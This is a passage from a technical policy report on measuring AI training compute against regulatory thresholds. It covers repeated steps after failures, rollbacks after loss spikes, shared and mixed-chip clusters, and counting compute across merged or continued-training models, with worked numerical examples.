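| Start-up, checkpointing and stalls | Loading the program, saving checkpoints, waiting for a chip that had stopped responding | 3 million |
| Idle allocation | Nothing, for example while engineers looked for a fault | 1 million |

During training steps, each chip performs 4×10^14 FLOP/s, or 1.44×10^18 FLOP an hour. The developer could reach any of three totals:

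- kept steps only: 7.2×10^25 FLOP
- kept and repeated steps: 7.34×10^25 FLOP
- all allocated hours: 7.92×10^25 FLOP

The first two figures are correct but measure different things. The third is 10 per cent above the figure for kept steps. It is wrong under any counting rule, because the training program measured the 40 per cent utilisation only during steps, and the chips did almost no arithmetic in the other 4 million chip-hours.

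A developer can also make a much larger error, an undercount, by relying on a default scheduler report that lists only the last attempt at each job. Suppose the example run consists of 13 week-long jobs, and the scheduler restarts each of them about 50 times. The last attempts would average about 3.3 hours, and adding up only those would give about 1.1 million chip-hours, or 1.5×10^24 FLOP. That is 2 per cent of the real total and below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

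The model method avoids both errors if the program saves its token counter in each checkpoint. When training returns to an older checkpoint, the counter goes back too, so its final value covers only the tokens in kept steps. A counter in a separate log file usually keeps going up and includes the tokens in repeated steps. The developer needs both counters because the difference between them is the amount of repeated work.

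### How much time large runs lose

Engineers commonly report effective training time, the share of elapsed time that a run spends on useful training. For the example run it is 50 ÷ 55, or 91 per cent. Definitions vary. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, elapsed time includes waiting in the queue, when a job holds no chips, and useful training excludes repeated steps. The researchers had no reliable way to measure repeated steps or start-up time across the clusters, so they assumed typical values. Google's *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) separates these losses from utilisation, using one measure for how well software keeps a job running and another for how well the program uses the chips.

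Meta reported in 2024 that, during 54 days of pretraining Llama 3 405B on 16,384 chips, the job stopped 466 times, or once every 2.8 hours. Maintenance and deliberate updates accounted for 47 of the stops. Meta attributed about 78 per cent of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Automated systems handled nearly all of the stops, and effective training time stayed above 90 per cent.

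Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that productive training took up to 97 per cent of the running time in a three-month run on 9,600 chips. Their system can save a checkpoint after every step while slowing training by less than 0.9 per cent, so little work has to be repeated after a failure. Across 778,135 jobs, 17.3 per cent of incidents were deliberate restarts to change code or data. In some of these restarts, engineers went back several steps to check that the new code reproduced the old results exactly.

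Restarts can also change a run's utilisation. As ByteDance's engineers installed faster code, MFU rose to 1.25 times its initial level in one large run and 1.58 times in another. A developer that applied the final utilisation to the whole run would overestimate the operations performed in the early weeks.

Smaller clusters have frequent interruptions too. *From Detection to Recovery* reports 224 training sessions across several servers in 73 days, about three a day, on a cluster of 504 GPUs.

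| Run | Chips | Effective training time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | Above 90% | Measured over 54 days |
| Wan and colleagues | 9,600 | Up to 97% | Measured over three months |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 | 95–97% | Measured on a recurring job |
| Salpekar and colleagues, ordinary restarts | About 100,000 | 44% | Calculated |
| Salpekar and colleagues, new method | About 98,000 | 80% | Based on measured recovery time |

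The companies wrote most of these reports to present their own systems, so the high figures may not be typical.

### Failures at 100,000 chips

Estimates of how often a job with 100,000 chips would fail range from once every 18 minutes to once every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues estimate once every 18 minutes, and Erben and colleagues about once every 30. The 50-minute figure comes from scaling up a 32,000-chip job that Salpekar and colleagues also describe, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, with eight chips in each server. Part of the difference may come from changes in hardware and software over time. On the larger of Meta's research clusters, the failure rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 per 1,000 servers per day within a year.

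The 44 per cent in the table is the share of time left for training if a job fails every 18 minutes and needs 10 minutes to recover, which leaves 8 minutes of every 18. This leaves out time spent repeating steps, so the real share could be lower. According to *PHOENIX*, jobs of this size commonly save a lasting checkpoint every 100 steps. At 20 seconds a step, that is once every 33 minutes, so a job that relied on those checkpoints alone would usually fail before it reached the next one.

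Meta's new method divides the chips into groups that each train on a different share of the data. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the others continue. While a group is recovering, each step processes less data than usual, so a developer who counts tokens by multiplying the number of steps by the normal batch size will get too high a total.

The example run is smaller, with 25,000 chips in 3,125 servers. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, it would stop about seven times a day, or once every 200 minutes. On average, a failure comes halfway between two checkpoints, so

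share of time spent on repeated steps ≈ checkpoint interval ÷ (2 × time between failures).

With checkpoints every seven minutes, repeated steps would take up 1.75 per cent of chip-hours, close to the example run's 1 million out of 55 million. Hourly checkpoints, which Meta's researchers found typical for larger jobs on their clusters, would raise the share to 15 per cent, or about 8 million chip-hours. That is 1.2×10^25 FLOP, enough to matter near a threshold if repeated steps count. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a reinforcement learning run that saved a checkpoint every two steps, so a failure on the training chips meant repeating at most two steps.

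Saving more often isn't free, because training may pause while the program writes the checkpoint. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* gives a standard approximation for the best interval:

best interval ≈ √(2 × time to save a checkpoint × time between failures).

With 200 minutes between failures, the best interval between checkpoints is about 45 minutes if saving one takes five minutes, but only about seven minutes if it takes seven seconds. A developer with slow storage will therefore repeat much more work than one with fast storage, even if they train identical models.

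### Rollbacks after loss spikes

Some repeated steps follow a sudden jump in the loss rather than a fault. Many of these spikes disappear within a few steps, but a long one can damage the model. Engineers may then resume the run from a checkpoint saved before the spike, sometimes with different data or settings. Google saw about 20 spikes while training PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, according to *COPUS* (2026). Its engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch of data that had triggered it.

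Skipping data does not always prevent further loss spikes. In an experiment described in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), researchers skipped every batch with an unusually high loss and restored an earlier training state, but more spikes followed. They suspect the cause was in the model's weights and training state rather than in individual batches. If so, a single problem can lead to several rollbacks.

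*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes such a case. The largest model's loss jumped near step 199,555, and the run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there or within a few steps. A rollback to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but new spikes followed. The run then resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 helped. If each of those forty attempts lasted only about 20 steps, together they repeated about 800 steps, far fewer than the single rollback to step 196,000 did. The number of interruptions is therefore a poor measure of how much computation a run repeated, although the program also had to start up again for each of the forty attempts.

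The developers rolled this model back 40 times over 450,000 steps of pretraining, not counting returns to the latest checkpoint. The deepest rollback erased 4,217 steps, or just under 1 per cent of pretraining. One of the smaller models lost 22,124 steps in a single rollback, or 2 per cent. *K2-Horizon* also reports that 69 per cent of the largest model's spikes in the first phase of pretraining occurred on branches that the developers later erased. That figure counts spikes rather than steps, so it does not measure the share of computation discarded.

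Rollbacks can make it harder to count tokens. If engineers skip data, the program's position in the dataset overstates the number of tokens in kept steps. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a different approach, used to train the model Ling. When a spike occurred, the program skipped that update to the weights and put the data back into later batches. The chips processed those tokens twice, but the run never returned to a checkpoint, so neither the restart log nor the step count would show the repetition.

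### Whether repeated steps count

None of the five counting rules compared earlier explicitly covers steps that a run loses and repeats. Two of them exclude recomputation, but that exclusion applies only to repetition within a single step, so it doesn't determine whether repeated steps count.

Lost steps are excluded for the same reason as discarded branches. Training restored the weights from before those steps, so nothing from them remains in the model. They contribute nothing to its capabilities and therefore fail the European Commission's test. Erben and colleagues would count only the final training run. If repeated steps counted, a model trained on an unreliable cluster would appear more capable than an identical one trained on a reliable cluster.

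By contrast, the project-wide count that Casper and colleagues propose would include failed attempts. SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original training run, and a developer could hardly deny that a lost step was part of that run when it happened. Counting everything is also easier to audit, because the regulator does not have to rely on the developer to report which steps it kept.

The case for exclusion is slightly weaker for rollbacks. A developer that tries the same stretch of training ten times and keeps the attempt without a loss spike has selected among them, much like one that trains ten branches and keeps the best. But this selection only gives the model what it would have learned if the first attempt had gone smoothly.

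Leaving out repeated steps therefore makes more sense for a threshold meant to track capability. SB 53 could support either reading, so a developer it covers should calculate the total both with and without repeated steps. The two totals differ by only 2 per cent in the example run, but the gap could exceed 15 per cent in a run with hourly checkpoints.

### Keeping and reporting the records

To calculate both totals, the developer needs to know which steps led to the final model. *AutoRL* (2026), a system that automates reinforcement learning experiments, records the earlier run and the starting checkpoint each time a run resumes. If a run resumes from checkpoint 100, its history includes the earlier run's steps up to 100 and then its own. The system keeps the later steps of the abandoned attempt separately. For an earlier open model, *K2-V2* (2025) reconstructed the successful run in a similar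 way, by joining the chain of checkpoints that led to the final weights. An auditor could use the same chain to check that a developer had not labelled useful training as a failed attempt.

Erben and colleagues argue that logs for each chip would be unwieldy to submit for a run on 100,000 chips, because failures would be frequent. They suggest that regulators consider accepting the average number of chips taking part, the average utilisation and the total running time instead. They also think that failures have little effect on compute estimates, citing an estimated 1 per cent reduction in utilisation for Llama 3.

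Averages are reasonable for a routine report, but they must all cover the same hours. For the example run, 55 million chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation would again give 7.92×10^25 FLOP. To get 7.2×10^25, the developer has to average the useful operations over all the allocated hours, which lowers utilisation to 36.4 per cent. A regulator that received only the averages could not tell which method the developer had used, so the developer should keep the detailed logs for an auditor.

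## Clusters shared by several jobs

The hardware method is simplest when each chip works for one job at a time and a run uses a fixed number of identical chips in one place. Many clusters don't meet all of these conditions, so the developer needs to know which measurements still cover only one job.

| Form of sharing | What the records can separate | What they cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Different jobs on different servers | Each job's chip-hours and chip activity | Traffic through shared network switches |
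| Different jobs on one server, each with its own chips | Each job's chip activity, given a record of which chips it held | Measurements of the whole server |
| Jobs in fixed partitions of one chip | Activity in each partition | Several processes within one partition |
| Processes taking turns on one chip | Roughly how busy each process kept the chip | The operations each process performed |
| A job that grows and shrinks | Each period, given a log of every change in size | Any period, if the log has only one chip count |
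| A run across several sites or rented chips | Each site's chip-hours | Chip activity at sites where the developer has no telemetry |

Readings are easy to attribute when whole chips are allocated to jobs, because each reading belongs to the job assigned to the chip at that moment. That assignment may change often, though. *GFS* (2025), a paper on scheduling, describes clusters where high-priority tasks share the chips with spot tasks, which run on spare capacity and are frequently preempted. A developer therefore can't assume that a server ran the same job all day.

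Measurements that cover more than one chip are less useful. NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics*, a page about its Run:ai cluster software, lists totals for each chip, workload and server. If two jobs run on one server, the server's total mixes them, so the developer should use the totals for each workload. Network traffic is harder to divide between jobs. On the *SAKURAONE* cluster, engineers could not attribute the switches' traffic to individual jobs, and the readings they took during a job on 32 servers also included a job on six others. An auditor checking a developer's figures against network traffic would face the same difficulty.

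### Partitions and time-slicing

Many NVIDIA chips have a mode called Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which divides a chip into as many as seven partitions. Each has its own memory and processor units. NVIDIA's *Profiling*, part of the manual for its DCGM monitoring tool, explains that DCGM can report on each partition as well as on the whole chip. In the manual's example, two partitions each have 42 of the 98 available units. The tensor cores are active in 95.2 per cent of cycles within each partition, so each one contributes

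0.952 × 42/98 = 0.408,

or about 41 per cent of the whole chip's capacity. Together they account for the 81.6 per cent that DCGM reports for the chip. A developer who forgot to multiply by 42/98 would count more than twice the real number of operations.

Speed tests in the same manual support attributing computation to each partition according to its share of the chip. A whole A100 chip reached about 253×10^12 FLOP/s in one test, and each partition reached about 108×10^12 FLOP/s in another. Each partition therefore ran at about 43 per cent of the whole chip's speed, which matches its share of 42/98.

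Time-slicing is a looser arrangement in which processes take turns on the chip. According to NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* (2025), the program that passes DCGM's readings to Kubernetes cannot link them to individual containers (packaged programs) when time-slicing is on. A developer also cannot reliably divide the work by the number of shares each job requests, because the chip gives every process equal time and a job can start any number of processes. For example, if two jobs request one share each, another requests two, and each runs one process, all three get equal time. Dividing the work by requested shares would attribute half of it to the last job instead of one-third.

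In *DCGM-Exporter*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes running two heavy tests on one time-sliced chip. The monitoring software reported the whole chip's utilisation, 95 per cent, for each test, so adding the two figures would give 190 per cent. The thread is weak evidence about other chips, because DCGM does not support the user's model of chip.

NVIDIA's *GRID Virtualization APIs* describes a function that returns a recent utilisation sample for every active process, except on chips in MIG mode. This contradicts Erben and colleagues' literal claim that no one can measure GPU utilisation for more than a single process. Each sample contains the process number, the time, and how busy the process kept the chip's processor units, memory and video hardware, according to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025). The samples don't include tensor-core activity or a number of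 operations. A developer that collects them while the jobs run can therefore divide the chip's time approximately among the jobs, but Erben and colleagues are right that the chip's own measurements don't show how many operations each process performed.

### Dividing a shared chip's work

Suppose two jobs share one chip for 10 hours, in partitions with four sevenths and three sevenths of its processor units. (All the figures in this example are invented.) One job trains a small model with 2×10^9 parameters on 10^9 tokens. The other uses a finished model of the same size to generate 6×10^8 tokens of answers for customers. The chip has the same peak rate as those in the example run, 10^15 FLOP/s, and the developer kept only the reading for the whole chip, which averaged 40 per cent of peak. In 10 hours the chip performed

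10^15 × 0.4 × 36,000 = 1.44×10^19 FLOP.

The training job's share depends on the rule that the developer uses to divide this total.

| Rule | Calculation | Charged to the training job |
|---|---|---|
| By time | Both jobs ran for 10 hours, so half each | 7.2×10^18 FLOP |
| By partition size | Four sevenths of the total | 8.2×10^18 FLOP |
| By tokens processed | 6 × (2×10^9) × 10^9 | 1.2×10^19 FLOP |
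| All to the largest training job | The whole total | 1.44×10^19 FLOP |

The token rule is the most accurate here. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the other job performed 2.4×10^18 FLOP, and the total for the two jobs matches the chip's reading. Splitting the reading by time or partition size assigns too little computation to the training job because that job used its part of the chip more intensively. Splitting it by number of tokens would also assign too little, about 9×10^18 FLOP, because training takes three times as many operations per token as generation.

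Attributing all the computation to the training job errs on the side of review. The difference is trivial for one chip, but over 100,000 chip-hours with the same proportions, splitting the computation between jobs by time would give 7.2×10^22 FLOP, below the EU's indicator of 10^23 for a general-purpose model, while attributing it all to training would give 1.44×10^23.

The cautious rule of assigning all of a shared chip's computation to the larger job can fail when both jobs are training runs, because the smaller job may belong to a model that is closer to a threshold. To be safe, the developer can count the full amount toward both models when it checks thresholds, as long as it counts the computation only once in the cluster's total.

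It makes sense to divide by tokens when the programs recorded them and to use the whole-chip figure otherwise. Erben and colleagues note that a provider could instead run counted and uncounted work on separate hardware, but that this may slow the work because the two groups of chips have to exchange data. They would prefer regulators to avoid rules that exclude particular techniques from the count, so that no one has to separate the two kinds of work.

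### Jobs that change size

Some training programs can gain or lose chips without stopping. The European Commission allows providers to apply the hardware formula separately to each period with a constant number of chips and add up the results.

Take an invented job that runs on 1,000 chips for 10 hours, 4,000 chips for the next 40 hours, and 2,000 chips for the last 10:

(1,000 × 10) + (4,000 × 40) + (2,000 × 10) = 190,000 chip-hours.

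At the example run's speed, this is 2.7×10^23 FLOP. If the log recorded only the job's starting size, the developer would calculate 60,000 chip-hours and 8.6×10^22 FLOP, less than a third of the real total. If chip readings are labeled with the job's number, the developer can work out the job's size at each moment by counting how many chips have readings under that number.

Utilisation can also change with the size of the job, so each period needs its own utilisation figure. When *SAKURAONE*'s engineers trained a standard test model on 256, 512 and 768 chips, each chip achieved 757, 815 and 711×10^12 FLOP/s. They also changed how the software divided the model between chips, so the number of chips alone may not explain the differences.

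### Mixed chip types

Large clusters often contain several generations of chips. *BootSeer* (2025), a study of how long training jobs take to start, covers a cluster with NVIDIA H800, A100 and V100 chips that received more than 28,000 jobs in one week. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the growth of mixed fleets to the rapid expansion of generative AI alongside continued use of older kinds of neural network. Even in a mixed cluster, a scheduler can give each job a single type of chip, but a long run may move from one type to another.

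The Commission tells providers with several chip types to average the chips' peak rates, weighted by the number of chips of each type. This works if every chip runs for the same length of time, but can mislead otherwise. For example, a hypothetical run uses 1,000 chips at a time for 1,000 hours. It uses older chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s for the first 100 hours and newer chips with a peak of 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s for the other 900. Utilisation is 40 per cent throughout.

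| Method | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by number of chips | 1,000 × (3.6×10^6) × (1.75×10^15) × 0.4 | 2.5×10^24 FLOP |
| Each type separately | 1.4×10^23 + 3.24×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 FLOP |

The averaged rate gives too low a total because it weights the two chip types equally, although the newer chips accounted for nine tenths of the hours. The shortfall is 34 per cent of the reported estimate, more than the 30 per cent error that the Commission allows. If the run had spent 900 hours on the older chips and 100 on the newer ones, the same method would have given a total 52 per cent too high.

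The Commission's instruction to split a run when the number of chips changes would not catch this mistake, because the number stays at 1,000. A developer should start a new period whenever the type changes too, or weight the average by chip-hours. Calculating each type separately is better still if their utilisation differs:

C = sum of (chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation) over all types and periods.

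### Several sites and rented chips

A developer that trains a model at several sites has to combine records from different systems, and this can happen even within one data centre. Shanghai AI Laboratory used Slurm on one of its two language-model clusters and Kubernetes on the other, according to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024). Separate schedulers may issue the same job number, so the combined record should give the cluster's name with each number. All sites should take their run identifiers from one register.

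When a single run trains at two sites at once, the developer should add the two sites' chip-hours, but check whether each site's token counter covers the whole run or only the tokens processed at that site. If each site's log recorded all 6×10^13 tokens in the example run's pretraining, adding the logs would double the calculated total to 1.44×10^26 FLOP and mistakenly put the model above the 10^26 threshold.

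The records available for rented chips depend on the service. A customer that controls whole servers may be able to install its own monitoring software, while one that pays for a managed training service may receive only a bill.

A bill that lists chip types and hours gives an upper limit on the computation a run used. The true figure may be much lower, because the bill may include hours when the chips were reserved but idle. The developer can get a better estimate with the model method.

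### How common sharing is

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* compares the laboratory's records with three older sets. The averages in the table are for GPU requests.

| Operator | Year | GPUs | Jobs | Average GPUs per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2017 | 2,490 | 113,000 | 1.9 |
| SenseTime | 2020 | 6,416 | 3.36 million | 3.7 |
| Alibaba | 2020 | 6,742 | 1.26 million | 0.7 |
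| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2023 | 4,704 | 1.09 million | 6.3 |

Alibaba's average is below one because its users could request a fraction of a chip. *MLaaS in the Wild* (Weng, Xiao and colleagues) describes that cluster as a service for many kinds of machine learning. Single-GPU jobs took more than 68 per cent of its GPU time, but less than 2 per cent on the Shanghai laboratory's two clusters, which were used only to develop language models.

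On the newer Shanghai cluster, pretraining made up 3.2 per cent of jobs but 94.0 per cent of GPU time, while evaluations made up 92.9 per cent of jobs but 0.8 per cent of GPU time. *SAKURAONE* reports a similar pattern in records from late 2024 and early 2025. Jobs on a single server made up 76.9 per cent of jobs but 1.8 per cent of GPU time, while those on 17 or more servers made up 3.3 per cent of jobs but 73.3 per cent of GPU time.

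Large jobs also kept their chips busier. At *SAKURAONE*, the median GPU utilisation was 98.4 per cent for jobs on 17 to 32 servers and 23.4 per cent for those on one server. GPU utilisation is a poor measure of operations, but a difference this large suggests that small jobs usually do much less computation per chip-hour. Applying the large jobs' utilisation to every job would therefore overstate the computation used by small projects.

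A developer should not filter out jobs that the scheduler marks as unfinished, because they can account for most of a cluster's GPU use. Cancelled jobs took 73.5 per cent of GPU time at *SAKURAONE*, where engineers often set a high maximum number of steps and stopped training once the model had learned enough. In Shanghai, completed jobs used only 20 to 30 per cent of GPU resources.

University clusters have a different mix of users. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) covers 7,399 jobs by 150 people in 12 departments over 10 days. Chemistry reserved 38.2 per cent of the GPU time and computer science 4.9 per cent. On the cluster described in *OmniPilot*, requests for a single H100 or A100 chip made up 81 per cent of demand. A high total of GPU hours on clusters like these is weak evidence that anyone is training a large AI model.

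### Reinforcement learning on shared chips

Erben and colleagues judge that frontier training rarely runs several models on one chip, because managing the memory would be too complicated. Records from language-model clusters support this, at least for pretraining. Shanghai's newer cluster had a median GPU utilisation of 99 per cent with three quarters of the chips' memory in use, which left little room for a second job. The researchers there also concluded that GPU-sharing techniques may not suit language models.

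However, these records mostly describe pretraining, fine-tuning and evaluation. In reinforcement learning, a model generates rollouts and then trains on them. A developer can use separate chips for the two activities or alternate between them on the same chips. Alternating makes chip sharing routine, and it avoids leaving one group of chips idle while it waits for the other.

This kind of sharing is easier to handle than sharing between unrelated models, because both activities belong to one run. If they alternate and the program logs each switch, the developer can divide the chip's readings by time, as it would for two successive jobs. If they overlap, it can use the token counts to divide the readings. If the rule counts both activities, the developer needs to separate them only to choose the right peak rate.

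Choosing the peak rate is difficult when a chip trains with 16-bit numbers and generates text with FP8, because GPU utilisation does not distinguish between the two formats. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak rate for the smallest number format as a cautious estimate. On an H100 that divides its active time equally between the two formats, this estimate would be about 33 per cent too high. A developer near a threshold would therefore benefit from logging the time spent in each format.

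Computation is harder to attribute to individual runs when a single generation service produces rollouts for several models in training and also answers customers. One process may handle requests for different runs at once, so even perfect measurements of each process could not separate the computation used by each run. The service itself has to record the run identifier and token count for every request.

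## Continued pretraining, branches and merged models

After assigning every job to a run, a developer still has to work out which runs contributed to each model. Developers often resume training a finished model on new text (continued pretraining), build several products on one base model, or average the weights of several versions. The new model starts from existing weights, so a count that begins with the newest run omits the computation used to produce them.

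A total therefore belongs to a set of weights and the earlier weights it came from, not to a job or a calendar period. Suppose the example run's developer finishes pretraining in December and trains the model on another 10^13 tokens in the new year. The new jobs perform

6 × (2×10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2×10^25 FLOP,

but the model's total is 7.2×10^25 + 1.2×10^25 = 8.4×10^25 FLOP. A log for the new year alone would show only the smaller figure. If the developer then compresses the weights so that the model runs on cheaper chips, the compressed version keeps the total of 8.4×10^25, even though making it took little computation.

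Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with the large pretraining run and includes any later development by the provider or on the provider's behalf, before or after release. California's act also adds the computation used for later modifications to that of the original run.

### The ancestry graph

An ancestry graph is a record of which checkpoint came from which. If a run starts from one checkpoint and produces another, the starting checkpoint is the parent of the new one, and the parent's own parents are ancestors too. Each entry in the graph holds only the computation added since its parents, so

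total for a model = computation added at its own checkpoint + computation added at each distinct ancestor.

The table applies this to the example run. The products and their figures are invented.

| Checkpoint | Parents | Tokens added | FLOP added | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 6×10^13 | 7.2×10^25 | 7.2×10^25 |
| Assistant | Base | 10^13 | 1.2×10^25 | 8.4×10^25 |
| Coder | Base | 5×10^12 | 6×10^24 | 7.8×10^25 |
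| Blend | Assistant and Coder | None | Negligible | 9.0×10^25 |

Assistant and Coder are two products built on the same base. Each product's total includes the base's 7.2×10^25 FLOP but not the computation used to train the other product further, because that computation never affected its weights. If the developer averages the two products' weights to make a third model, Blend, both products are its ancestors. Blend's total therefore includes the further training of both products but counts the base only once.

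Adding the totals for Assistant and Coder would give 1.62×10^26 FLOP, which is above the 10^26 threshold, although the developer's chips performed only 9.0×10^25 FLOP for the whole family. A program can avoid counting shared computation twice by starting at the finished model, following the links back to every ancestor, and skipping any checkpoint it has already visited. It can't do this if each checkpoint stores only a running total, because it can't work out how much computation the two models share from 8.4×10^25 and 7.8×10^25 alone.

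Merges are easy to miss because averaging takes only a few operations per weight, and an engineer can do it with a short script that barely shows up in the scheduler's log. The script should record every parent model, just as a training job records the checkpoint it read. Otherwise, an auditor might trace Blend back to Assistant and never learn that Coder was also a parent.

The Commission defines a model broadly. If all later development by the provider belongs to the same model, products like Assistant and Coder could be one model with a total of 9.0×10^25 FLOP rather than two with separate totals. The guidelines do not specify how to add up parallel branches, which could affect whether a model near a threshold exceeds it. For example, if a base model uses 7×10^24 FLOP and two products each add 2×10^24, counting the products separately gives two totals of 9×10^24, below the EU's systemic-risk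 threshold of 10^25, while counting them as one model gives 1.1×10^25, above it.

Separate totals fit the Commission's general rule better, because that rule covers compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and training Assistant contributed nothing to Coder. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want to regulate "model families" instead of individual models, since putting near-identical models through the same requirements twice is often impractical. A regulator could regulate by family and still use the highest total of any model in the family to decide whether the requirements apply.

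### Stages in published models

Few developers publish enough detail for an outsider to draw an ancestry graph. AllenAI does, because it releases the intermediate checkpoints of its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how AllenAI trained a model with 32 billion parameters. The operation counts in the table come from the short formula, 6 × P × D, which leaves out attention.

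| Stage of Olmo 3 32B | Tokens | FLOP | Chips and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion | 1.06×10^24 | 512 for 9.5 days, then 1,024 for 35 days |
| Midtraining, branch 1 | 100 billion | 1.9×10^22 | 512 for up to 1.5 days |
| Midtraining, branch 2 | 100 billion | 1.9×10^22 | 512 for up to 1.5 days |
| Training on longer texts | 100 billion | 1.9×10^22 | 1,024 for about a day |
| Total | 5.8 trillion | 1.11×10^24 | |

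Midtraining is a short stage on selected, higher-quality data. AllenAI trained the two branches at the same time and then merged them. Counting each branch's full history would give about 2.2×10^24 FLOP, nearly twice the real total. An overview in the same paper could lead to an undercount, because it describes midtraining as a stage of 100 billion tokens, which is the size of the dataset. The two branches together processed 200 billion tokens.

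AllenAI counted the shared base once in its totals for the previous generation. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), it pretrained the smallest of three models on 3.90 trillion tokens, trained three branches from it on 50 billion tokens each, and averaged the branches. The published total of 4.05 trillion tokens is the base plus the three branches. Counting the base again for each branch would have given 11.85 trillion. Although one developer's practice is not a standard, AllenAI chose the method that an ancestry graph requires without having a legal threshold in view.

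A developer that counted only the first stage of base training would miss more for some models than for others. The later stages made up between 4 and 11 per cent of the tokens for the three OLMo 2 models and 29 per cent for SmolLM3, another open model. SmolLM3's developers used 8 trillion tokens in the first stage and 3.2 trillion in the later ones, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

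Continued pretraining under a new product name can be even larger. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax made its M1 model by training an earlier one, MiniMax-Text-01, on 7.5 trillion more tokens, which is more than Olmo 3's entire base training. A developer that sorted such jobs by product name would find the 7.5 trillion tokens but none of the training that produced the earlier model.

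Fine-tuning also creates branches. For Olmo 3, AllenAI tried four learning rates (settings for how far each update moves the weights), using 256 chips for 36 hours on each, or 36,864 chip-hours in total. It then spent about 12 hours on evaluation, merging and checks. Any attempt that AllenAI merged into the final model is an ancestor, and the others are discarded branches. Without a record of the merge, the relevant figure could be anywhere from 9,216 to 36,864 chip-hours.

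Ettinger and colleagues note that developers often report a model's cost as a single total, as DeepSeek did for V3. A single total is enough for a successor that starts from the finished weights. But a successor that starts from a checkpoint partway through training should inherit only the computation up to that point, so the developer needs a figure for each stage, and preferably for each saved checkpoint.

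### Rules for combined models

The Commission tells providers to count the compute used to train all the weights they combine, whether they merge finished models or start a new model from old weights.

For merged models, Erben and colleagues count "unique compute", which includes any shared base only once, as in an ancestry graph. For models assembled from existing ones, such as a mixture-of-experts model whose experts began as separate models, they count only the largest component.

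They illustrate the problem with ten models of 10^25 FLOP each. The table gives the total for a model that combines all ten, before any further training. The right-hand column is an added variation in which the ten models share a base that took 9×10^24 FLOP, and each adds 10^24 of its own.

| Rule | Ten unrelated models | Ten models with a shared base |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, counting the base once | 10^26 | 1.9×10^25 |
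| Erben and colleagues, if the developer averages the weights | 10^26 | 1.9×10^25 |
| Erben and colleagues, if the developer uses the models as experts | 10^25 | 10^25 |

The rules differ by a factor of ten for unrelated models, which is the whole distance between the European and Californian thresholds.

Erben and colleagues base the largest-component rule on an analogy with ensembles, in which a program sends each question to the most suitable model or picks the best of several answers. Ensembling doesn't change the models' weights, and they argue that an ensemble typically has no abilities that its members lack. They expect assembled models to draw similarly on existing capabilities.

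The analogy is weak when the old models are only a starting point, because further training changes the experts' weights and teaches them to work together. The argument would also apply to merging, which Erben and colleagues think brings diminishing returns, yet they count every merged model's unique compute. They also add up the training compute of separate text and image models that a developer fuses into one. Under their rules, the same ten unrelated models can therefore total 10^26 or 10^25 FLOP, depending on how the developer joins them.

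They also choose the rule because it is practical. It saves work when the components come from other companies, since rough estimates are often enough to identify the largest. It saves little work for a developer that trained all ten models itself, because that developer already has the figures.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could hide computation by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. For example, training one component with 9.9×10^24 FLOP and nine with 9×10^24 FLOP each would take about 9.1×10^25 FLOP in total, but the rule would count only 9.9×10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. They see no evidence that this practice will become common or make training more efficient, and they suggest that regulators reconsider the rule if developers start to exploit it. But a regulator that receives only the largest component's figure is unlikely to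 notice if they do.

Adding up the computation used for every merged model also has drawbacks. Ten models trained on much the same web pages, using 10^26 FLOP in total, would have largely overlapping knowledge, so merging them would probably produce a weaker model than a single run of 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues worry that thresholds could discourage useful techniques such as merging, which is standard at some companies. The documented cases suggest that merging usually adds little to the total when the models share a base. For the smallest OLMo 2 model, the three branches added about 4 per cent to the base's total.

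Counting each distinct ancestor once is the better default. The result doesn't depend on how the developer combines the weights, and the method removes the largest source of overcounting. A developer that believes the total overstates what its model can do can also report the largest component.

### Weights from another company

When a company builds on another company's model, it may be unclear which of them is responsible for the total computation. Under the Commission's test, a company that modifies another provider's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission set the threshold as a fraction because training on a given amount of text takes more computation for a larger model, and it wanted to treat small and large models equally. In July 2025, it expected few modifications to reach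 this threshold.

If a second company modified the example run's base, its limit would be a third of 7.2×10^25 FLOP, or 2.4×10^25, enough to train on 2×10^13 more tokens. Continued pretraining on 10^13 tokens would use half of that limit, so the second company would not become the provider. If it exceeded the limit, it would take on the duties for a model with systemic risk, including notifying the Commission, because the original model was already classified that way. Its technical documentation would need to cover only the modification.

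When the second company does not know the original total and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses the relevant threshold instead, which is 10^25 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP otherwise. A third of these thresholds is 3.3×10^24 and 3.3×10^22 FLOP, respectively.

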